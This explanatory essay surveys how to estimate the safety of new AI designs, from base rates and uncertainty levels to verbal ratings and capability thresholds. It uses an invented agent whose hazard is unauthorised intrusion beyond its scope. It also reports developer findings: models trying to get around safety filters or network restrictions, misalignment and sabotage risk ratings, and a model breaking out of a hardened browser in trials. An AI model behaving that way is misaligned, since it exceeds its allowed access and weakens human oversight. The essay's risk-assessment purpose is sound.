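# Estimating the safety of a new AI design: methods between formal proof and guesswork

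## Why a new AI design has no ready-made safety probability

A safety estimate for an AI design is a judgement of how likely the design is to cause serious harm once people use it. Companies need one before they release a system, and regulators increasingly ask for one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers signed at the Seoul AI Safety Summit among the frameworks that call for such assessments, and notes that these largely leave the method open. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

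A new AI design has no record of years of wide use on which to base a safety estimate, and engineers can't describe the design and its surroundings completely enough to calculate one. The people who have to decide about it therefore fall back on methods between a rigorous calculation and an arbitrary number.

### The example agent

Suppose a company has built a new AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running commands and using software tools. In its first year, this example agent will have network access and do 100,000 software-maintenance tasks, such as updating libraries and repairing faults. The example question is how probable it is that the agent makes at least one serious intrusion outside its authorised scope in that year. It makes such an intrusion if it enters a computer system without permission and reads private data or changes something there. All figures about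 this agent, here and in later sections, are invented.

The wording of the question matters a good deal. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the point that one and the same system may have a low probability of harm if the event is harm in a single interaction, and a much higher one if the event is harm in some interaction during the year, because the chance accumulates across users and across time. If every task of the example agent carries the same chance p of a serious intrusion, independently of the other tasks, the chance of at least one in the year is

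1 − (1 − p)^100,000.

If p is 1 in 1,000,000, this probability is 9.5%. If p is 1 in 100,000, it is 63%, and if p is 1 in 10,000, an intrusion is practically certain. A developer could truthfully describe the agent as safe in 99.999% of tasks even though an intrusion within the year is more likely than not.

### Why counting and calculating both fail

The formula needs a value for p, but the example agent has done no tasks, so there are no results to count. Airlines can count from flight data, and drug regulators can count cases of harm. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the example of liver damage from a medicine, which doctors can identify with laboratory tests, record in patient files and add up across cases. Other agents have records, but before using them someone must judge that those agents are similar enough to this one.

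Even a long record does not give a single accident probability if the underlying process changes. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) describes a study of earthquakes and tsunamis around the Fukushima nuclear plant that used data going back to the year 840. Because large earthquakes had become more frequent over that period, the analysts had to choose whether to calculate the probability of an accident with a constant earthquake rate or a rising one. AI developers revise their systems far more often than earthquake rates change.

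The other obvious way is to calculate p from the design, as nuclear engineers did when their industry was young. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them through a logical structure. The engineers had few commercial reactors to learn from, but they knew what the parts were and how each could fail, and for some parts they could use figures from US Navy submarine reactors.

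An AI system does not come with a comparable list of parts. Its behaviour results from billions of numerical values fitted to data during training. Its developers therefore lack a complete "first-principles blueprint" of its internal logic, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) puts it. The system's surroundings are at least as hard to describe. The example agent will encounter other people's servers, with unsecured passwords and undocumented settings, and observing it in a laboratory gives little certainty about what it will do there.

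*Dark Speculation* goes further and treats this difficulty as conceptual. A probability measure requires events that we can state and tell apart, but with the most advanced AI, nobody has yet conceived of some of the relevant events. This is a strong objection to any attempt to list all the harms of AI and give each a probability. It has less force against the example question, because "at least one serious intrusion" is a definite event even if nobody can list all the ways it might happen. An analyst who works from such a list can add an entry for "some other way", but will have very little basis for the probability assigned to it.

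### From derivation to bare number

Probability estimates range from those that follow from stated premises by valid steps to pure guesses. If a die is balanced and the throws are independent, the chance of at least one six in four throws is 1 − (5/6)^4, or about 52%, and anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the result. Someone is guessing if they put the risk from the example agent at 5% but cannot say why it is not 1% or 20%, or what evidence would change their mind.

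Most real estimates combine derivation with guesswork. The formula for the example agent is validly derived, but if its user guessed p, the result is no better founded than p. The arithmetic can even do harm, because people tend to give too much weight to numbers that look precise. Touzet and colleagues warn about this tendency while arguing in favour of quantification. The methods in the middle of the range differ mainly in how they obtain the inputs that nobody can count or derive.

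### Probability as frequency and as belief

A frequency is the number of times an outcome occurs divided by the number of trials. If 3 of 1,000 parts crack, the frequency of cracking is 0.3%. A subjective probability is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, a historian may assign a probability of 0.8 to a disputed letter being genuine, although there is no series of such letters to count. The example question calls for a subjective probability because the agent's first year will happen only once.

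Uncertainty can be divided in a similar way. Aleatoric uncertainty (often written "aleatory") comes from chance in the world, such as which face a balanced die will show. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as whether the die is balanced. Chance partly determines whether any of the 100,000 tasks leads the example agent past an unprotected server. Its developers could know how the agent behaves when it finds one, but they do not. Touzet and colleagues hold that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic.

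Researchers disagree about whether a probability can express lack of knowledge. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* ties probability to aleatoric uncertainty and reports disagreement about how to include epistemic uncertainty. Paté-Cornell takes the Bayesian view that a probability is a degree of belief, which covers both kinds of uncertainty and is revised by fixed rules as new information arrives. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that frequencies are not enough to describe epistemic uncertainty and that risk scientists often suggest subjective probabilities instead.

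The sceptics are right that a probability alone doesn't show how strong the knowledge behind it is. One person may put 0.5 on heads because she has tossed the coin a thousand times, and another because he knows nothing about the coin. A decision-maker who sees only the two numbers can't tell them apart. Risk scientists therefore often report the strength of the knowledge along with the probability, so that the decision-maker can judge, for instance, whether to gather more data first. That seems better than refusing to give a probability, which would leave the company to decide about the example agent without stating its beliefs.

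Degrees of belief can be checked for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain.

### A probability inside a claim, and confidence in the claim

The statement "this system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks" is a claim about the system's probability of failure, and it is either true or false. Confidence in the claim is the subjective probability that it is true, and doubt is 1 minus confidence. An engineer may be 99% confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks but only 60% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000,000. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, depend on distinguishing the probability of failure from confidence in a claim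 about it.

Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the example agent's rate of serious intrusions is no higher than 1 in 1,000,000 tasks. If the claim is true, the chance of an intrusion in the year is at most 9.5%. The answer to the example question also depends on the 30% chance that the claim is false, and the assessor has not yet said what happens in that case. At worst, an intrusion would then be certain, and the overall chance could be as high as 0.7 × 9.5% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 37%. Because 30 percentage points of that total come from the doubt, tightening the claim to 1 in 10,000,000 at the same confidence would lower this upper limit only to about 31%.

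### Six levels of treating uncertainty

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which an analyst can work out and show uncertainty, and discusses when the fullest treatment is worth doing. The table applies these levels to the example agent, assuming that the assessor gives a probability of 0.7 to a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000,000 and 0.3 to a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000.

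| Level | What the analyst produces | Result for the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The name of the hazard, or the ways the system can fail | The agent may enter systems outside its scope |
| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | Intrusion into the most sensitive system within its reach |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A rate of 1 in 100,000, hence 63% for the year |
| 3 | A best estimate | The likelier rate, 1 in 1,000,000, hence 9.5% |
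| 4 | One distribution that merges both sorts of uncertainty | 0.7 × 9.5% + 0.3 × 63%, or about 26% |
| 5 | A family of distributions that keeps them apart | 9.5% with weight 0.7, and 63% with weight 0.3 |

*Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002), a thesis in fire safety engineering at Lund University, considers how useful the levels are in practice. Naming the hazard is enough when precautions are cheap and the decision is clear. If the example agent can do its work without a network connection, the company can cut the connection without estimating a probability. Level 1 adds the size of the possible loss, and is enough when the decision depends only on the worst loss. Abrahamsson found it of little practical value because an analyst can always imagine a worse loss.

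Level 2 considers only what one can reasonably expect. Many engineering disciplines take this approach, for example when designing public buildings to withstand a severe but plausible fire. It is less useful for choosing between options, because an analyst cannot tell how cautious each upper bound is, and the option with the higher bound may have the lower average risk. Best estimates at Level 3 correct this problem and are common in cost-benefit analysis, but a reader who sees only "9.5%" cannot tell that the assessor gives a 30% chance to a rate ten times as high.

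Level 4 includes that possibility in the result, which raises the figure to 26%. Level 5 also gives the reason for the figure by separating epistemic uncertainty, which further study can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. Analysts usually do this with two nested rounds of simulation: an outer round draws a possible rate from the assessor's beliefs, and an inner round simulates many years at that rate. Tests that showed which of the two rates was correct would change the company's estimate from 26% to either 9.5% or 63%. Once the company knew the rate was 1 in 1,000,000, it could lower the 9.5% only by changing the agent or giving it fewer tasks, not by further study.

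For high-stakes decisions about AI, Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the upper levels. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of advice to the US Environmental Protection Agency, instead describes a continuum of approaches. It advises analysts to start simply and go further only while the best choice remains unclear and a wrong one would be serious. If simple bounds already show that one option is better than the rest, the analysis can stop there. Further analysis also takes time, during which people may remain exposed to a hazard.

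The committee also described how a sophisticated analysis can mislead. In assessing a rule on air pollution, the agency ran a formal probabilistic analysis of the health studies and of the monetary values it assigned to the benefits, but treated its models of emissions and of how pollutants spread as certain. Its published 95% intervals left out the uncertainty in those models, so they were not true 95% intervals. A Level 5 analysis of the example agent would have the same weakness if the weights 0.7 and 0.3 were themselves guesses. The levels describe how fully an analyst shows uncertainty, so even a high-level analysis can rest on poor inputs.

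### Four questions to put to any method

Paté-Cornell lists five sources of inputs for estimating the safety of a new system: data from actual operation, data on similar parts used elsewhere, tests, models and expert opinion. All of these have known defects when the system is an AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmark tests are most useful for showing whether a capability exists and are little help in estimating how likely it is to be used, incidents are reported selectively, and experts struggle to make informed judgements without prior data to calibrate on.

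Two teams estimating the same risk may not get the same answer. Abrahamsson examined about twenty risk analyses from Swedish planning and licensing. Their methods, models and assumptions differed so much that the results were hard to compare, even though the analyses covered familiar things such as transport and hazardous plants. Many were so opaque that an outsider could hardly reproduce them. Even when two teams agree, both may be wrong because they share a mistaken input.

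A safety estimate should change when new evidence arrives. Several near misses preceded the 2010 blowout of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico. In Paté-Cornell's account, the crew hoped that because no catastrophe had happened yet, none would happen on their watch. If the example agent tries a leaked password on an outside server in its second month and fails, a good method lets its users work out how far the estimated risk should rise.

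*Can anyone check the estimate against outcomes?* This is the hardest requirement to meet. By the end of the year, the example agent will either have made a serious intrusion or not, and an estimate of 26% is compatible with both. Calibration can be checked only over many estimates, and even then a forecaster who gives the long-run average every day may be well calibrated without helping anyone predict what will happen tomorrow. Analysts can instead apply a method to past cases and compare its results with what happened, although Jackson and colleagues caution that sources differ widely in the damage they report for past incidents. Operators can also check forecasts of smaller events. The agent may try to access systems it should leave alone dozens of times in a year without causing a serious intrusion, and operators can compare a forecast of those attempts with the logs within weeks. They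 would still have to judge how often an attempt turns into a serious intrusion.

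## Base rates, analogies and adjusted guesses

The quickest way to answer the example question is to start from how often similar systems have caused the same harm. Forecasters choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one, and find its base rate, the share of those cases in which the event happened. They then adjust the base rate for whatever is different about the new system and check the result against other things they believe.

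Starting from past cases guards against the common error of ignoring a base rate one already knows. Psychologists found that students who expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When asked about earlier assignments, the students said they had finished those one day before the deadline too.

### The four steps

Suppose an assessor knows of ten comparable agents that did software maintenance with network access for a year, two of which made a serious intrusion. The base rate is 20%.

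The assessor then adjusts for the amount of work. The example agent will do 100,000 tasks, and the assessor assumes that each of the ten agents did half as many. If every task carries the same independent risk, the chance of a year without an intrusion falls from 0.8 to 0.8², or 0.64, and the estimated chance of an intrusion rises to 36%. The example agent also has a network filter that the others lacked, which its developers believe would stop three out of four intrusions. If they are right, each task carries a quarter of the risk, so the chance of a year without an intrusion is the fourth root of 0.64, or about 0.89, and the estimate falls to 11%.

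The adjustment for the number of tasks is better founded than the one for the filter, because the number of tasks is on record, while "three out of four" is the developers' opinion. If the filter stops only half of the intrusions, the estimate is 20%, and if it stops nine out of ten, the estimate is about 4%.

Finally, the assessor compares the 11% with her other judgements. Suppose she had earlier put the chance of a serious intrusion through a leaked password at 15%. She can't hold both views, because one way of breaking in cannot be more probable than all the ways together. She has to think further, because she can't tell from the conflict alone which figure is wrong.

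### Which cases count as similar

A second assessor might describe the example agent as maintenance software and compare it with ordinary software tools. If 1 of 1,000 such tools made a serious intrusion in a year, the base rate is 0.1%. The two assessors' base rates differ 200-fold before either makes an adjustment.

If the ten agents are a random sample, the two intrusions give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 56% for the true rate. For the thousand tools, the interval is about 0.003% to 0.6%. The intervals do not overlap, and larger samples would measure each rate more precisely without showing which one applies to the example agent.

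Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecast's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the events in the reference class. The example agent chooses its own commands, as the ten other agents do, whereas an ordinary backup program runs the commands its programmers wrote and will not try a password it happens to find. This is a strong reason to prefer the class of agents for the example question. For a different question, such as whether a faulty update will delete files, the thousand tools might be the better guide.

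If agents had the same intrusion rate as ordinary tools, the chance of two or more intrusions among the ten agents on record would be about 1 in 22,000. Agents as a group are therefore very unlikely to share that rate, and anyone who uses the lower rate for the example agent has to explain why it is an exception.

The estimate also depends on how the cases were chosen. If the assessor found the ten agents through news reports about intrusions, 20% is too high, and if their operators kept poor logs, it may be too low. Older cases may describe technology that no longer exists. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal makes this point about deaths caused by AI. A trend fitted to the few deaths so far would probably yield a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current systems rather than the future ones that people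 worry about. Narrowing the class to recent agents with a similar filter would make the cases more alike, but it might leave one case or none.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of difficulty in estimating probabilities from past cases. Past tosses of a coin are a highly reliable guide to the next one. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to estimate. As an example, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The example question probably lies between car accidents and Greece, since a few agents with a similar job exist but they differ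 from one another in ways that may matter.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The US intelligence community sponsored a four-year series of tournaments in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The organisers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event that then occurs, and 40% to its not occurring, scores 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32.

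In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour. In each of the four years, forecasters who took it scored 6 to 11% better than a control group. That improvement would lower a score of 0.32 to between 0.28 and 0.30. The first item on the module's checklist was to search for comparison classes.

This is good evidence that a little training helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of base rates, because the training in probability also covered statistical models and common biases. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that other participants instead learned to work through scenarios, by questioning assumptions and considering best and worst cases, and improved by about the same 10%. The questions were also about politics and economics, where history offers many parallels. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, training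 cannot produce good forecasts where there is little useful evidence.

### The dispute over made-up numbers

Even the careful estimate of 11% includes a guess about the filter, and many estimates of AI risk are almost entirely guesswork. The blogger Scott Alexander defends stating such estimates anyway in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He points out that good forecasters give one-off political events probabilities such as 17% without a formal model and are still well calibrated. An oil trader, for example, would do better in the long run by acting on these numbers than on random ones. He argues that numbers that are well calibrated and useful for decisions should be treated as probabilities, whatever one thinks a probability really is.

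Alexander has also defended using invented statistics as a check on intuition. His example is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors think a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of cancer, but the correct answer is 7.8%. A doctor who doesn't remember how common the disease is might guess 3%. With that number, the correct formula gives about 20%, which is still far closer to the truth than her colleagues' intuition. The arithmetic helps because people are worse at combining probabilities than at guessing the separate parts.

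Alexander's argument about overconfidence concerns very small probabilities. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance is in effect claiming that they could make a million equally well-supported statements and be wrong about once. Alexander calculates that these statements, at 25 to a page, would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. People are nowhere near this reliable. In experiments he cites that used true-or-false trivia questions, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time.

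That 5% does not estimate AI risk or how often engineers err. Tiny probabilities can also be reasonable. Alexander is happy to say that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because he knows roughly how many tickets there are and that only one will win. He asks that anyone who states a tiny probability base it on a model of that kind and consider how likely the model is to be wrong. A developer who put the example agent's chance of a serious intrusion at one in a million for the year would not meet this standard by pointing to 1,000 ordinary tools, since even those tools had serious intrusions at a thousand times that rate.

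The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, takes nearly the opposite view of invented numbers, although he accepts that the laws of probability govern all reasoning under uncertainty. "Numbers should come from numbers", he writes. A baseball player catches a ball without calculating a probability distribution for where it will land, and would do worse if he tried. Similarly, a person's unspoken sense of uncertainty may work better than a number forced out of it.

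Yudkowsky's main example is a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published arguments that it could not destroy the world. The speaker assigned a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 to an error in those arguments, and a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that the world would be destroyed if there was one. Multiplying these gives a chance of destruction of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted the concern that the physicists might be mistaken, but objected that the figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. He also objected that they made it seem that another physics paper could change the answer, when the speaker would probably have given the same figures whatever physicists had published. He would rather have debated the general rule of banning experiments whenever the proof of their safety might contain an error.

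One reply is that splitting a worry into two numbers lets other people dispute each one separately, which they cannot do with a vague feeling of unease. A physicist could accept the 1 in 1,000 chance of an error and still argue that most errors would not make the collider dangerous. The reply is convincing only if the person who made up the numbers is willing to change them, but people tend to stay close to a figure once they have stated it.

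Yudkowsky also admits that two of his judgements conflict. A machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did, yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He prefers to live with the conflict rather than change one judgement just to make them agree. Alexander would probably see this as the kind of error that stating numbers is supposed to expose.

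In practice the two disagree less than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that putting a feeling into numbers can reveal contradictions, and that any numerical foundation is likely to be better than a vague feeling. The 20% from the ten agents has such a foundation, while the filter's "three out of four" does not yet. The developers could provide one by staging intrusions and counting how many the filter stops.

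Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that decisions don't need such numbers. People can instead propose options, criticise them, and choose the one that survives best, with more rounds of criticism for more important decisions. For the example agent, this might lead the company to choose a short list of approved servers over open network access. This method works less well when every option has survived some criticism and the company must decide whether a remaining risk is worth removing, since that depends on how large the risk is.

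### Events without precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic, and argue that all of them fail.

An inductive estimate needs a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor find none that is close enough. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A deductive estimate needs a reliable theory. Scientists have one for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they can calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and government policy. That leaves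 subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that the forecaster doesn't have to explain. In one forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among experienced forecasters.

They argue that a track record can't show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Only 1 event in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and the cautious forecaster loses very little on those events, so the difference in average score is tiny compared with the effect of luck. By their calculation, being 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead would take about a trillion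 forecasts under the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. An organisation could collect 1,000 forecasts of rare software faults, but not 1,000 questions about human extinction, so the objection still applies to that subject.

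Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that probabilities for unique events can be meaningful, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify to those affected. A company deciding whether to release the example agent is in a different position, and it can at least name a reference class. A regulator who wanted to ban the agent because of an 11% estimate would need to explain to its makers where the 11% came from.

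One reply to their essay is that its doubts about probability estimates also apply to its own recommendations. They write that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement of probability about an event without precedent. They also advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader answered that policies should then also help if the risk is high. This reply doesn't make any particular estimate reliable, but it shows that a government that ignores the estimates will still act on some belief about the risk.

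### From "very uncertain" to "probably safe"

People who distrust estimates sometimes treat the risk as small. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the results of a change as radical as advanced AI, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, read this as a call for humility about broad judgements of whether AI will be good or bad. Cowen also called extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that society should go ahead. Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), criticised the step from "we can't predict anything about this" to "it will be fine".

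He considers three ways of making sense of that step. One is that it might rest on a base rate. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began have not killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the earlier one died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing either class requires an argument that it fits better, and uncertainty is not such an argument.

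The step might instead rest on counting possibilities. If AI could turn out in a hundred ways and extinction is one of them, extinction seems to have a 1% probability. But an analyst could lower this figure by dividing the harmless outcomes more finely. Similarly, the example agent's estimated risk would fall each time someone thought of another harmless thing it might do.

People may also assume that a danger has zero probability until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with the early days of Covid-19, when some doctors took the lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a reason to believe it did not occur.

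Alexander's own rule of assigning 50% under complete ignorance has a weakness similar to counting possibilities. Dividing the outcomes into "intrusion or no intrusion" gives an intrusion a probability of 50%, but dividing them into "no attempt, failed attempt or successful intrusion" gives it a third. In the 2024 essay, Alexander puts less weight on the rule because hardly anyone is completely ignorant. He argues that the probability for AI should start low, because most technologies have not destroyed the world, and then rise, because AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The assessor also started from a base rate and adjusted it for the example agent.

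Uncertainty about the right class can raise or lower an estimate, depending on which class the assessor favors. With base rates of 20% for agents and 0.1% for tools, an assessor who is 90% sure that agents are the right class gets 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 18%, a tenth lower than the base rate for agents. An assessor who is 90% sure of tools gets 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the base rate for tools. To keep his estimate below 1%, he could give agents a weight of no more than about 4.5%.

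## Verbal ratings, risk scales and threshold judgements

In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced their main risk judgements in words rather than in figures like the 11% for the example agent. Some were ratings, such as "very low" or "low". Others were findings on whether a system had crossed a threshold, a level set in advance at which the developer has to take stronger precautions.

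### From evidence to a rating

The company behind the example agent could produce a rating in five steps. It first defines the levels, for example by calling the chance of a serious intrusion during the year "very low" below 1%, "low" from 1% to 10%, "moderate" from 10% to 50% and "high" above that. Its staff then gather evidence, such as test results and the records of similar agents, and compare it with the definitions. People who did not write the assessment look for faults in it. Finally, the company records the rating and the reasons for it.

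An estimate of 11% makes the rating "moderate". A reviewer might object that the network filter would stop four out of five intrusions, not three out of four, which would lower the estimate to 8.5% and the rating to "low". The two assessments hardly differ, but a reader who sees only the words can't know that. If the company had never defined its levels, the reviewer could not show that the rating should change.

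### How people read probability words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him what chance they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

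In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer reports a test in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about other phrases.

US intelligence analysts and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, have since adopted fixed scales.

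| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An 11% chance of a serious intrusion by the example agent counts as "very unlikely" on the American scale but only "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Publishing a scale also doesn't ensure that readers use it. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries. Participants took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

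Both scales are coarse at the bottom, which matters for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and a company might reasonably accept the smaller risk but refuse the larger. The IPCC rates confidence on a separate scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This lets it distinguish an improbable event from one it knows little about.

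### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk

Anthropic rates the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting on aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in the summer of 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, again gave the rating "very low". The main argument was that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and no more worrying in its behaviour, than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had already rated very low. Anthropic also cited an automated audit of the model's behaviour and monitoring of its use inside the company. This kind of comparison saves work, but if the earlier model's rating was too low, the new rating will be wrong for the same reason.

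The summary of the system card reports that fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. It gives no probability of a catastrophe. To estimate that risk from the reported frequency, an assessor would still have to judge how often such attempts succeed and how much damage they could do.

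The rating "very low" also covered different levels of risk. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic qualified its rating of Opus 5 in a similar way, considering the risk higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Without numerical limits, readers can't tell how much the risk could rise before the rating had to change.

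Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) changed the rating in August. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the new rating as "low rather than very low". The company explained that it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating "low" and referred to the August report. The different ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 therefore don't mean that Anthropic found the newer model more dangerous.

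Uncertainty can justify raising a rating. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a serious intrusion at 1% if the example agent stays within its limits and at 50% if it doesn't. If she is 95% sure that it stays within them, the overall chance is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. If incidents with similar agents reduce her confidence to 80%, the chance rises to 10.8%, and the rating on the company's scale goes from "low" to "moderate", although nobody has changed the agent.

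In the August report, Anthropic builds its overall verbal judgement from smaller ones. For example, it considers undetected misalignment that is both severe and general "very unlikely", based on four lines of argument. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately adverse training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

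The more these four arguments overlap, the less they reduce the probability together. Suppose someone starts from even odds, then divides the odds by four for each "unlikely" and by two for each "somewhat unlikely". If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability could remain near 20%, the same as for a single "unlikely". The arguments probably overlap somewhat, since experience with earlier models comes partly from the same kinds of tests used to assess new ones.

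Outside reviewers can question such steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 2025 pilot report and later the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change during this process. Even so, reviewers who see only the finished argument can check its reasoning better than they can check whether the developer left out unfavourable evidence.

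### Findings about capability thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a system can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before the company releases a model with "High" capabilities. A model with "Critical" capabilities needs these safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

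OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. It based this finding on preliminary internal evaluations and expert assessments. It then tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built another test from 20 newer flaws, during which the model found and used two previously unknown ones. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

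OpenAI gave no probability in either announcement. "Cannot rule out" and "meets the threshold" set different standards of proof. If reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold, a company that acts on serious doubt will take precautions, while one that waits until the chance exceeds 50% will not yet. Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" applies to almost any capable model, so someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify precautions.

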